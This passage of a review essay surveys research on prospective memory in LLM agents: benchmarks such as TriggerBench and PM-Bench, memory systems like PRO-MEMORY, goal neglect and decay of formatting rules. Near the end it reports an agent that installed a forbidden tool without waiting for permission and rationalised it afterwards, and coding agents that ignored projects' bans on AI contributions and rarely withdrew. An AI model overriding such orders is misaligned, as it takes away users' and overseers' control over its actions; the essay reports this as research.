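None of these experiments isolates Δₜ for an agent, but the test would be easy to run. A developer could copy an agent late in a long job, remove the earlier reminders from one copy's history, and give both copies the same reminder at a point where it applies. If the copy that has seen many reminders follows the reminder less often, it has habituated. *Omni-Life* recommends testing reminder schedules on material that includes both quiet periods and moments that call for action. Without the quiet periods, an agent that acted on every reminder would get a perfect score.

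## Recognising that an old note applies now

A harness can easily attach a reminder to a delete command, but many notes become relevant through events that nobody thought to list. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example from software development. To find out why a look-up keeps hanging, a developer disables the check that lets only administrators delete users, and mentions this to her assistant. Three hours later, she says the feature is ready and asks the assistant to deploy it to production for a midnight release. Unless somebody restores the check first, any logged-in user will be able to delete anyone else's account.

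Each message is harmless on its own, and they share almost no words except "auth", short for authentication. The assistant has to connect them before it can warn her. Many memory systems look for old notes with a similarity search, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The search returns the notes whose embeddings are closest to that of the latest message. A search based on the release request will tend to return notes about releases and may miss the one about the disabled check.

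### How people notice that the moment has come

McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015), in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, describe two ways people remember an event-based intention. In monitoring, a person keeps the intention in mind and looks out for the cue. In spontaneous retrieval, the person isn't looking for the cue, but meeting it brings the intention to mind. For example, seeing a friend may remind you that you have a message for her.

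Monitoring takes effort. In one experiment, people had to judge whether strings of letters were real words while watching for six target words. Watching for the targets slowed their judgements, and those who slowed down the most caught more targets.

Spontaneous retrieval takes less effort, but it depends on what the person is doing when the cue appears. Someone deciding whether "rake" is a word has to think about that word, so "rake" is a good cue, which psychologists call focal. "Any word beginning with r" is a poor, non-focal cue, because the task doesn't draw attention to first letters. To see how people manage without monitoring, researchers had them do more than 500 rounds of the word task before any target appeared. By then most had stopped looking out for it. They still did well with a focal target, but very badly with a non-focal one.

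The release request looks like a non-focal cue, since preparing a release gives the assistant no particular reason to think about who can delete users. This is only an inference, as nobody has tested whether the distinction between focal and non-focal cues works the same way in models.

More monitoring doesn't necessarily help an agent. Liu and Gabriel also ran PM-Bench with a coordinating agent and three specialists, each tracking a different kind of signal. Across eight models, these teams checked hidden sources such as email 1,661 times, compared with 106 for single agents without support. Yet the teams were bad at deciding what to do with the evidence they collected. Their average F1 score was 45.2%, against 60.0% for the single agents, and they missed more than half of the tasks whose cues were in plain view.

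People also miss cues when they are busy. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes experiments in which generating random numbers, a very demanding second task, disrupted spontaneous retrieval, but a moderately demanding second task did not.

### If-then plans

People can make a cue more effective by making it specific when they form the intention. In *Effect of Encoding on Prospective Memory*, participants carried out 82% of their intentions when they had learned a specific cue and 75% when the cue was less specific.

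An implementation intention is a plan that pairs a cue with an action, in the form "If I encounter situation X, then I will do Y." *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* reports that an analysis of 94 studies found such plans helped people reach their goals, with an effect of 0.61 standard deviations. The effect on prospective memory in younger adults was 0.45, and studies of older adults have had mixed results. The plans may work partly by making the cue more memorable. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* cites a study in which people remembered the cues from their if-then plans better than other cues, 15 minutes and two days later.

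If-then plans may help most when the cue is non-specific. In *Effect of Encoding on Prospective Memory*, these plans raised performance from about 70% to 80% with non-specific cues, but made almost no difference with specific ones. The evidence for this pattern was borderline (p = 0.068).

There is less evidence that if-then plans help people with brain damage. Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001), in *Reflective and reflexive action control in patients with frontal brain lesions*, concluded that deliberate and automatic control of action can work independently. An if-then plan might therefore help someone who has trouble with deliberate planning but whose automatic control still works. *Identification of Cognitive Training for Individuals with Parkinson's Disease* describes a randomised trial in which people who learned to make if-then plans rated their everyday prospective memory higher than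 people who learned to rehearse their tasks aloud, but these were the patients' own ratings. In the trial protocol *Improving adherence to medication in stroke survivors (IAMSS)*, patients write down when and where they will take their pills and what they will be doing at the time. The protocol cites an earlier trial in which a similar plan helped people with epilepsy take their medicine, but it has no results for stroke. It isn't clear that if-then plans help after a traumatic brain injury.

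People with amnesia may also forget the plan. *Episodic future thinking together with observational learning benefits prospective memory* reports that another method helped some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Those who were functioning relatively well did better when they both imagined the future situation and learned by observation.

An agent doesn't have to memorise its plan, because the harness can store it. The assistant could write, "If anyone asks to release the authentication service, restore the administrator check first," instead of only "administrator check disabled". The longer note contains words likely to appear in the request, so a search has a better chance of finding it. The model does part of the matching when it writes the note, while the reason the shortcut is dangerous is still in its context. The evidence for if-then plans comes from people,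 so the approach is worth testing directly on agents.

### The design of TriggerBench

TriggerBench, published in June 2026, tests whether language models can make this kind of connection. It has 1,265 tasks based on 488 scenarios. In each scenario, the user mentions something in passing, the conversation moves on, and then the user says something that makes the earlier remark important. The scenarios cover five kinds of problem:

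- an object or situation the user may forget, such as a cello in the boot of a taxi
- a deadline, such as moving laboratory samples to a centrifuge within 45 minutes
- a personal rule, such as not spending more than $50 on a takeaway
- a task the user interrupted and meant to resume
- a coding shortcut, such as the disabled check

Every scenario has a clean version, in which the final message contains only the trigger, and an overloaded version, which adds an unrelated request to the end of it. About three-fifths of the scenarios also have a control version, in which the assistant should stay silent because the user has already solved the problem or is following the rule. In one control, the developer notices the disabled check and restores it before asking for the release.

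For 440 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues wrote a matching recall question, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?" These questions show whether a model that fails to bring up the fact unprompted can still retrieve it when asked.

The researchers checked that GPT-4.1 could solve each scenario when it saw only the original remark and the trigger. They also removed scenarios in which the model could guess the right warning from the trigger alone. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks agreed with those of two human experts, both co-authors of the paper, on 93% to 94% of a sample of 104.

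### Recall without recognition

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly when asked directly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Without being asked, it gave the right reminder more than 90% of the time when given only the remark and the trigger, but less than 40% of the time in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 96% to 44%.

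The recall questions used the same conversations, so the model could retrieve the information even when it failed to give a reminder. In those cases, it lacked a question that specified what to look for.

Personal rules were an exception, and GPT-4o still caught about 90% of violations at 100,000 tokens. A request to order sushi for $85 has a lot in common with a rule about expensive takeaways, whereas in the object, deadline and interruption scenarios, at least 94% of the triggers shared no content words with the original remark. Developers who test an agent only on rules that resemble the forbidden request will therefore overestimate its performance.

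Telling the model that a remark might matter later helped a great deal. In another experiment, the original remark included an added request for the assistant to speak up if the user later seemed to have forgotten it. The request revealed nothing about the trigger, but it raised GPT-4.1's success with forgotten objects and situations from 57% to 100%, and from 32% to 81% with 40,000 tokens of conversation. It also made the model slightly more likely to give a reminder when it wasn't needed.

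When an agent records something that somebody will have to undo, finish or check, it can label the note as unfinished business, not just as a fact. This is an easy way to improve a memory system.

A model's own reasoning can also make it less likely to act on an earlier remark. In one test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had to solve a problem from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, between the remark and the trigger. It gave the reminder about 76% of the time when the problem took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% of the time when it took about 50,000.

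Length doesn't explain all of this. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gave the reminder 47% of the time after solving the problem and 38% of the time after getting it wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that failed attempts use up more of the model's capacity. That would resemble the effect that generating random numbers has on people, but the experiment can't show that the cause is the same. A harness could still recheck the notes after a long or unsuccessful task.

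### Why search and memory systems miss the note

The table shows how often different systems did the right thing in conversations averaging 2,500 tokens. All these models are older than the best models available in December 2026.

| System | Spoke up, clean trigger | Spoke up, overloaded trigger | Stayed silent in controls | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full history | 63% | 22% | 83% | 52% |
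| GPT-4.1, full history | 73% | 37% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, similarity search | 69% | 28% | 63% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, A-MEM | 51% | 23% | 56% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1, Mem0 | 71% | 34% | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1, core notes always visible | 75% | 54% | 55% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort, full history | 98% | 92% | 44% | 83% |

A-MEM links and rewrites its notes as the conversation goes on, and Mem0 condenses the conversation into short facts. Both rely on similarity search to find a note later, and both did worse than GPT-4.1 did when given the whole conversation. That isn't always possible on long jobs. With 40,000 tokens of history, GPT-4.1's overall score fell to 45%, though search did worse still, at 38%.

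The best of the four memory systems was a simplified version of Letta. It has a searchable archive and keeps up to 2,000 characters of core notes in the model's prompt at all times. After each turn, a model decides whether to add anything to the core notes. In one scenario, a user mentions that he and his partner always drink an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 pm. Later, while sorting photographs, he asks what time it is. The other three systems retrieved messages about photography and told him it was 4:35. The Letta system had put the toast in its core notes, so it told him the time and reminded him that he had ten minutes.

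The core notes helped most with deadlines. Similarity search found the relevant remark in 57% of clean deadline tasks but only 15% of overloaded ones, because the extra request changed the search query. The core notes contained the remark about 90% of the time in both kinds of task.

Core notes also led to more unneeded reminders. GPT-4.1 stayed silent in only 55% of the controls with core notes, compared with 77% with the full history. The Letta system still scores higher overall because the benchmark has more than three times as many tasks that call for a reminder as controls. The full history might be the better choice for an agent that should stay silent more often.

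In the coding scenarios, search found the remark every time. This was easy because the conversations averaged only nine turns and the search returned six. Searching months of notes on a real project would be much harder.

An agent can also find the note and still fail to act on it. On average across all scenarios, search found the main remark in about 80% of clean tasks, but the model gave the right reminder in 69%. With overloaded triggers, the figures were 49% and 28%. Developers should record separately whether the search found the note and whether the model acted on it, since a better search won't fix a failure to act.

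### Misses and false alarms

GPT-5.2 rarely missed a necessary reminder, but it gave unnecessary ones in 56% of the controls. GPT-4o gave far fewer unnecessary reminders but missed far more of the necessary ones. The difference partly reflects how readily each model gives reminders rather than how well it recognises when one is needed. A model that gives them more readily tends to miss fewer necessary reminders and give more unnecessary ones, even if it is no better at telling them apart.

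Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions for a sample of 260 tasks to see how much depended on them. They told GPT-4o to remind the user "at the slightest hint of relevance" and GPT-5.2 to intervene only when absolutely necessary.

| Model and instructions | Spoke up, clean | Spoke up, overloaded | Stayed silent in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 60% | 19% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, told to be vigilant | 88% | 65% | 53% |
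| GPT-5.2, told to be cautious | 95% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, standard | 99% | 92% | 42% |

Two very different models got similar results when given opposite instructions. Neither instruction made a model better on every measure. The standard instructions also affect the main results, since in most scenarios they tell the model that a heads-up "is better than letting the user forget". Some of GPT-5.2's false alarms may come from following that advice.

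The controls are deliberately close calls, in which a real problem has only just gone away or a request only just complies with a rule. The 56% figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 would interrupt half of all ordinary conversations. A developer would also need to test ordinary messages unrelated to any note.

The right balance depends on the consequences. Suppose the probability that a note applies is p, a missed reminder costs M, and an unnecessary one costs F. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM, and speaking up has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The assistant should therefore speak up when

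p > F / (F + M)

If releasing software without the administrator check would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the assistant should ask even when the chance that the check is still missing is just above 1%. If a missed reminder and an unnecessary one are equally bad, it should ask only when the chance is above 50%. One general instruction to be vigilant or cautious can't suit both cases. A better approach is to record with each note how serious missing it would be.

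What the agent does when it thinks a note applies also matters. A false alarm is an unnecessary sentence in TriggerBench, but an unnecessary action in PM-Bench, such as an unwanted phone call. An agent can ask a question even when it is fairly unsure that the note applies, but it should have much better evidence before it takes an action that is hard to reverse.

### PRO-MEMORY

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, try to reduce misses and false alarms together. Their system, PRO-MEMORY, keeps a list of things the agent still intends to do, separate from its other memories. Each entry has the form

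m = ⟨id, g, c, ω, P⟩

where id is a label, g is the goal, c is the condition for acting, ω records whether the task happens once or repeatedly, and P lists the messages that support the entry. Suppose a user asks the agent to share some slides once they have been approved. PRO-MEMORY handles the request in four stages.

1. Forming: the model records the goal of sharing the slides, the condition of approval and a link to the user's message. If the user gives no condition, it leaves c blank and doesn't make one up.
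2. Maintaining: the entry stays on the list even if nobody mentions the slides again. If the user changes the timing, the model links the new message to the entry without rewriting the original.
3. Cueing: when something new happens, the model picks out the entries it might affect and rereads the linked messages. For each one, it decides to act, to wait or to look up a missing fact, or it judges that someone has already met the goal or withdrawn it. A message about revising the slides means wait, and a notice of approval means act.
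4. Enacting: the system combines the actions suggested by the list with those the agent was already planning, and reviews them. Once it has issued a one-time action, it takes the entry off the list.

Unlike similarity search, the cueing stage separates whether a message is relevant to a note from whether it is time to act on that note. For example, a message about revisions is relevant to the slides, but it doesn't mean that it is time to share them.

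Bei and colleagues tested PRO-MEMORY with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 on two benchmarks, PM-Bench and ProactiveBench. In ProactiveBench, an assistant watches someone code or write and decides when to offer help. With Sonnet, PRO-MEMORY scored 76.0% on PM-Bench, compared with 52.2% for the same model without a memory system and 72.7% for the memory agent developed by Wu and colleagues at Meta. PRO-MEMORY came first in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, but Wu and colleagues' agent scored slightly higher with GLM-4.7 on PM-Bench.

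The comparison on PM-Bench isn't quite even, because with the two Claude models PRO-MEMORY received feedback from the evaluator after each simulated day and used it to improve later decisions, while the other systems got none. In repeated runs with three of the models, its average lead over the best rival was 3.9 points with the feedback and 1.9 without it. On ProactiveBench, it led by 11.5 points without feedback, but the automated judge rejected 39% of the offers of help that PRO-MEMORY made with Sonnet. None of the models used extended reasoning, so it isn't clear how much the system would add to a current model that does.

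Another experiment tested PRO-MEMORY with parts removed. Discarding the list of intentions at every new event lowered the PM-Bench score by only about two points, probably because the agent still had its own context to work from. Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered Haiku's score by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarms. In a test as short as PM-Bench, checking the original request before acting may matter more than storing the intention. The list could matter much more after several rounds of compaction, but the experiment didn't test that.

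### Raising the rank of a note

PRO-MEMORY calls a language model at every step, which takes time and money. *Memory That Looks Forward* proposes a cheaper method that changes only the order of the search results. It keeps a ledger of commitments, each with a date or a condition, and links each commitment to the notes it concerns. When the date arrives or the condition matches, the commitment "fires" and the linked notes move up the ranking. The experiments scored each note as

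score = cos × (1 + W × b)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the note and the latest message, which is higher when their embeddings are more alike. The boost b is 1 if the note belongs to a commitment that has fired and is still open, and 0 otherwise. W sets the size of the boost and defaults to 0.3.

Suppose the note about the administrator check has a similarity of 0.45 to the release request, and an irrelevant note about an earlier release has 0.55. An ordinary search puts the irrelevant note first. If the release request triggers the commitment, the score of the note about the check becomes 0.45 × 1.3 = 0.585, and that note moves into first place.

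The boost multiplies the similarity because adding a fixed amount had let important but unrelated notes crowd into the results. But multiplying can't bring a note with very low similarity into the results. Another version tried in the paper adds notes from fired commitments whatever their similarity, which seems safer for rules and obligations that the agent must not miss.

The test used 48 new dialogues modelled on TriggerBench, whose data had not yet been released. In the 22 hardest tasks, ordinary search never put the right note in its top five, while the default boost did so 95.5% of the time. In 74 easier tasks, the boost raised the rate from 55% to 100%. In another 53 tasks, the user had already dealt with the commitment, and the system never boosted the note.

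These results are a best case. The ledger came from the correct answers, so the test doesn't show whether a system could work out the commitments from a conversation. Recognising the trigger is the weakest part. The method uses keywords and dates, and it recognised only 13 of 16 reworded triggers. The test also covers only the search results, and TriggerBench shows that a model may have the right note and still not mention it.

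The paper's dialogues were written without checking them against the search system, so they give some indication of how often the problem arises. In two batches, only 17% and 29% were hard, meaning that the right note ranked in the bottom half of the conversation. TriggerBench may therefore make search look worse than it is in everyday use, since in most of its scenarios the trigger and the original remark share no words. But even the easier cases weren't very easy, as ordinary search put the right note in the top five only about 43% of the time across all 96 tasks.

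### Closing a finished intention

People sometimes carry out an intention that is no longer relevant, which psychologists call a commission error. *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* gives the example of someone who buys bread, passes another shop and buys bread again.

To study these errors, researchers give people a task such as pressing a key whenever a certain symbol appears. They then tell them the task is over but keep showing the symbol. *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* explains that these experiments also include unusual symbols that were never cues, to check whether people are just reacting to anything odd.

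An old cue can bring an intention to mind even when people know they don't need to act on it yet. In an experiment by McDaniel and colleagues, 82 people learned a task and then heard that they wouldn't have to do it until later. None reported thinking about the task before the first cue appeared, but about 40% did when asked again just after a cue.

People can also make these errors with a task they have never carried out. In *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, the researchers cancelled a task before any cue had appeared. Some participants still responded to the cues, and more did so when the cues appeared on a coloured background.

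*The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* gives three possible explanations for commission errors. The cue may trigger the action automatically, people may keep watching for the cue, or they may fail to suppress the old intention. If the first explanation is right, an if-then plan could make these errors more likely, because it strengthens the link between the cue and the action.

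*Automaticity and Control in Prospective Memory* describes a computer model of prospective memory that shows how the first two explanations differ. With monitoring turned off but the link between the cue and the intention intact, the model still responded to 9.4% of old cues. When the link was also weakened by half, the rate fell to 0.2%.

Agents make similar mistakes, although the causes may differ. In one PM-Bench task, the agent had to phone an insurance desk at a set time, but a later message cancelled the call. An agent using A-MEM still proposed the call. PRO-MEMORY took the cancelled call off its list and did nothing when the original time came. When Bei and colleagues stopped the system from removing one-time tasks after acting on them, false alarms rose for both Claude models they tested.

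The same thing could happen with search. It may return the original request without the later message that cancelled it, which is one possible reason GPT-4.1 stayed silent less often with the memory systems than with the full history. In *Memory That Looks Forward*, the boost would have fired in all 53 finished cases if the system had ignored that they were finished.

A harness can switch off a trigger completely without deleting the note, which a person can't do with a memory. *Memory That Looks Forward* marks the commitment as resolved and keeps the entry, so an overseer can still see what the agent had to do and when it stopped being necessary.

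Deciding when a task is finished is harder. PRO-MEMORY closes a one-time task as soon as the agent issues the action, but Bei and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the user's goal was met. An email can bounce, and a developer can read a warning about the disabled administrator check and forget to act on it. The assistant should therefore keep that note open after giving the warning, until the check is back in the code, which the harness can confirm by reading the file.

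## Remembering a fact without acting on it

An agent may have the right note in its context and still not act on it. Similarly, some people with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, can repeat an instruction but don't carry it out. Psychologists call this goal neglect. It differs from amnesia because the person still knows what to do.

### Goal neglect in patients

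In a classic study, Shallice and Burgess described three patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes. According to *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* (Carlesimo, di Paola and colleagues, 2014), these patients performed mostly normally on several tests of executive function but failed when they had to coordinate several tasks, both in the laboratory and in real life. Shallice and Burgess concluded that the main problem was planning.

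Poor planning can't explain every case, as Carlesimo and colleagues found with two patients. V.B., aged 24, had injured his head as a child. He had a degree in philosophy and scored normally on tests of memory, planning and attention, yet he missed so many rehabilitation sessions that his treatment stopped. G.P., aged 18, had been in a car crash about a year earlier and had a poorer memory for words.

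The researchers showed each patient words in groups of four. He had to repeat each group, and press a key if it contained a target word. Before starting, he had to say what he was supposed to do, and after each round the researchers tested whether he still remembered the targets. When there were four targets, V.B. pressed the key for 16.7% of the targets he still remembered, and G.P. for none. Healthy people pressed it for about 70% to 80%.

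In a second test, each patient had to carry out four simple actions, such as switching on a light, after 15 minutes. Over four attempts, G.P. never started without a prompt and V.B. started once, while healthy people started 3.6 times on average. But when the examiner asked whether they were supposed to do something, both patients remembered nearly all the actions.

A prompt at the right moment helped these men, while a better record of the instructions would not have helped much. Two patients are too few to show how common the problem is. The comparison to an agent that ignores a visible rule is also only an inference, since nobody has shown that the two failures have the same cause.

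### Testing recall and action on the same fact

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) similarly tested whether AI systems could both recall each fact and act on it. They gave 16 systems the chat histories of 50 invented users, which contained 1,000 personal preferences and needs. For a user with hay fever, the recall question was "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In a separate session, the action test was a request for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. A system passed the action test if GPT-5 judged that its answer took the allergy into account better than an answer from the same model without any memory.

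TriggerBench also included recall questions, but Feng and colleagues made the comparison their main measure. The utilisation rate is the share of remembered facts that the system also acts on:

utilisation rate = (facts recalled and acted on) / (all facts recalled)

Suppose a system has ten facts to remember and recalls eight. It acts on five of those eight, and happens to give a suitable answer for one of the two it didn't recall. It passes six of the ten action tests, or 60%, but its utilisation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%, because that rate includes only the facts it recalled.

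The user stated each fact directly, mentioned it in passing while asking for something else, or only implied it in a conversation about a related topic.

| System | Recalled, stated directly | Recalled, mentioned in passing | Recalled, implied | Average utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o, full history | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
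| Gemini 3.1 Flash, full history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | about two thirds |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest utilisation rate, but it still ignored about a third of the facts it could recall. Adding the Mem0 memory system more than tripled the rate for GPT-4o-mini. Facts mentioned in passing were the hardest to recall, even harder than those the user only implied. For example, an allergy is only a detail when a user asks for help with an email that happens to mention sneezing.

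The lowest rates may overstate how much the systems used their memory. Zep, another memory system, recalled only 2.3% of the facts mentioned in passing but passed 10.8% of the matching action tests. At least 8.5% of its answers must have passed for some reason other than recall, such as luck. If luck alone can produce a pass rate of nearly 10%, GPT-4o-mini's 16.3% isn't far above that.

Health facts had the lowest utilisation rate, followed by facts about therapy and emotions. The systems remembered the therapy facts better than any other kind, so poor recall doesn't explain why they rarely used them. Feng and colleagues suggest that acting on such facts takes more specialised knowledge than recommending a favourite cuisine. An average over all kinds of facts can hide the failures that could hurt someone, so developers should report results for health facts separately.

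### Why the systems failed to act

To find out what had gone wrong, Feng and colleagues reran all 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 had recalled a fact but not acted on it. First they gave the model the original conversation containing the fact. If it still failed, they gave it the fact in a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy."

In 30.7% of the failures, giving the model the original conversation was enough, so the search had failed to find it. In another 53.0%, the model needed the plain sentence, which means it had the conversation but missed what mattered in it. In the remaining 16.2%, the cases closest to goal neglect, the model read the plain sentence and still did not act on it. Some of the other cases may have passed the second time by luck, since the researchers reran only the failures.

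As with the note about the disabled administrator check, storing the fact together with what it implies would probably help, such as "Has hay fever, so avoid pollen when planning trips."

More recently, *We Are What We Remember* (2026), which tests characters in long dialogues, found the same gap. In 64 of the sampled failures, the model had the relevant memory in its input but didn't use it, and in 36 the memory was missing.

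Reasoning before answering may help. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models know that they need a tool and whether they then use it. For the standard version of Qwen3-235B, the share of cases in which it knew was 42.6 points higher than the share in which it acted correctly. The gap was only 2.0 points for the version that reasons first. Feng and colleagues' tests would be worth repeating with current reasoning models, because knowing that a tool is needed isn't the same as remembering an allergy.

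### Adding a second task

Mittal, whose tests of reminders appeared earlier, also measured how much a second task interferes with a formatting rule. The second task, such as a trivia question, some arithmetic or an article to summarise, came after the original request and its rule. The drop in compliance is

Δ = CR(I) − CR(I + T)

where CR is the share of answers that obey the rule, I is the original prompt, and T is the added task.

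The three models obeyed the rule 86% to 89% of the time without the extra task, and less often with it. Mittal gives the drop as 2% to 21%, although the individual results range from about 1 to 20 percentage points. The drop was generally largest when the prompt added five arithmetic problems.

Compliance fell most for rules about the end of an answer. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with a rule to finish on an exact phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely changed. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a rule about the ending may not become relevant until the model has written hundreds of words. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

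Some of these failures may not be forgetting. One prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no further words, and then asked for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song correctly and wrote the summary underneath. Mittal counts this as a failure because "Peace!" wasn't the end of the whole reply, but a person might well have done the same. Mittal examined 187 failures by hand, and 44 were of this type. A rule should state whether it covers part of the work or all of it.

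The rules also made the models worse at the added tasks. O4-mini solved 93% of single arithmetic problems without a formatting rule and 86% with one. Mittal highlights a fall from 93% to 27%, but the 27% comes from prompts with three problems instead of one.

### Prohibitions in a long conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) seems to contradict Mittal. In the study, 12 models investigated a fault in a web application. On the second turn, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required it to include something, and five prohibited it from including something. The investigation continued until the user asked for a written report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. A program then checked the report against every rule.

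Gamage reports results by rule for four models. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule almost perfectly throughout. The table shows how often the other three followed each rule at turns 5 and 25, with 30 trials per figure.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a set marker | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
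| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

In Gamage's table, the ban on bullet points broke down badly in two models, and Mistral also began to violate the ban on code blocks, but the other bans mostly held. Nemotron and Qwen were both unreliable on one requirement, the marker at the end. These results support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist.

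The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, rules about the ending were fragile and bans on particular words held up well. They disagree about bullet points and code blocks.

At turn 13, every one of Mistral's reports contained the incident number, but 63% also had forbidden bullet points. An overseer who checked only for the number would have thought the agent was following its policy, so each important prohibition needs its own check. Gamage tested only formatting, so it is unknown whether bans on leaking passwords decay in the same way.

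### Whether length explains the difference

Conversation length can't account for all of the difference between Mittal's results and Gamage's, though it probably accounts for some of the decline in Mistral and Qwen. Mittal tested single replies, while Gamage's conversations ran to 25 turns. But the three models in the table were already breaking the ban on bullet points 23% to 40% of the time at turn 5. They were also still obeying the ban on "however" at turn 25, when the policy file was equally far back for both rules.

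Gamage also added about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions to some conversations. Across all the models, the amount of text rather than the number of turns predicted failures. But for Mistral, the extra text lowered compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50% at turn 5 and made no difference at turn 25, when compliance was 20% with or without it.

Models may also copy their own earlier replies. Once an agent has used bullet points, its next reply has an example to follow. Similarly, each reply that starts with "STATUS:" makes the next more likely to start that way, which could be why Nemotron got better at meeting the requirements. Mittal's models had no earlier replies to copy. Gamage acknowledges the copying problem and suggests replacing the agent's earlier replies with ones that obey every rule, then testing the agent late in the conversation.

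Another possibility is that models struggle with rules that go against their habits. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) identified such rules partly by running tasks without the rule and seeing what models did. All 12 models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did worse on these rules than on the rules as a whole, by an average of 5.8 points.

That gap understates the effect, because the rules as a whole include the difficult ones. If f is the share of judgements that concern rules against the models' habits, then

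overall accuracy − accuracy on those rules = (1 − f) × (accuracy on the other rules − accuracy on those rules)

Here f is about 0.52, so the models did about 5.8 / 0.48 ≈ 12 points better on the other rules.

Models tend to use bullet points in incident reports, so habit could explain why the ban on bullet points failed and the ban on "however" didn't. But models also tend to use commas, and Mittal's models had little trouble avoiding them in short prompts. Habit and length may matter most together, but neither study varied both. Huang and colleagues also found that failures were concentrated among rules that demand action, which fits Mittal's results better than Gamage's.

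### Forgetting a rule and overriding it

An agent can also break a rule it has taken into account. *ContextCov* (2026), which studies instruction files for coding agents, calls this override, when the model puts a common coding habit or finishing the task ahead of the rule. The paper distinguishes it from omission, when the model pays no attention to the rule.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that appears to have overridden an order. A user had told the agent not to install a tool, but it also had a general instruction to be resourceful. After someone forwarded it ordinary material that made the tool look useful, it asked for permission to install it and went ahead without waiting for an answer. It later said that the benefits "surely" invalidated the earlier order. Like the confession in the PocketOS case, this explanation is weak evidence because the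 agent produced it afterwards. But if the agent had weighed the order and rejected it, a reminder might not have helped.

The best evidence that a visible rule may not be enough comes from *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). They asked four agents to fix problems in open-source projects that had rules about AI. Some projects wanted contributors to disclose AI use, and others banned AI contributions.

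When the researchers then quoted the relevant rule in a file that the agents load automatically, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 77% of runs, up from 37%. In 3 of 30 runs, GPT-5.5 refused to contribute to projects that banned AI, and the other three agents never refused. Even after the agents received a message that they had broken the ban and a request to withdraw, the agent that withdrew most often did so only 23% of the time.

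These agents had the rule and still didn't stop, which suggests that adding a step to a job is much easier for an agent than giving up the job. However, they may have given priority to the user who asked for the fix, so the result doesn't prove that agents ignore every rule requiring restraint.

### Rewriting a prohibition as a check

The studies above suggest that a rule is safer when obeying it leaves a trace. If the rule is "Quote the user's approval before every delete command", the harness can check for the quotation, whereas an agent that obeys "Never delete anything without approval" leaves nothing to check. Quoting also makes the agent return to the user's own words just before it acts, and each correct quotation gives it an example to follow next time. This is an inference, and no published experiment seems to compare these two rules for deletions.

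*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test. The researchers added one rule to the instruction files for 86 coding tasks, requiring the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule four ways and ran each version three times on every task. The table shows how often the agent marked every function it should have.

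| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement: add the comment to every function you add or change | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Requirement with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Condition: if you add or change a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition: never add or change a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

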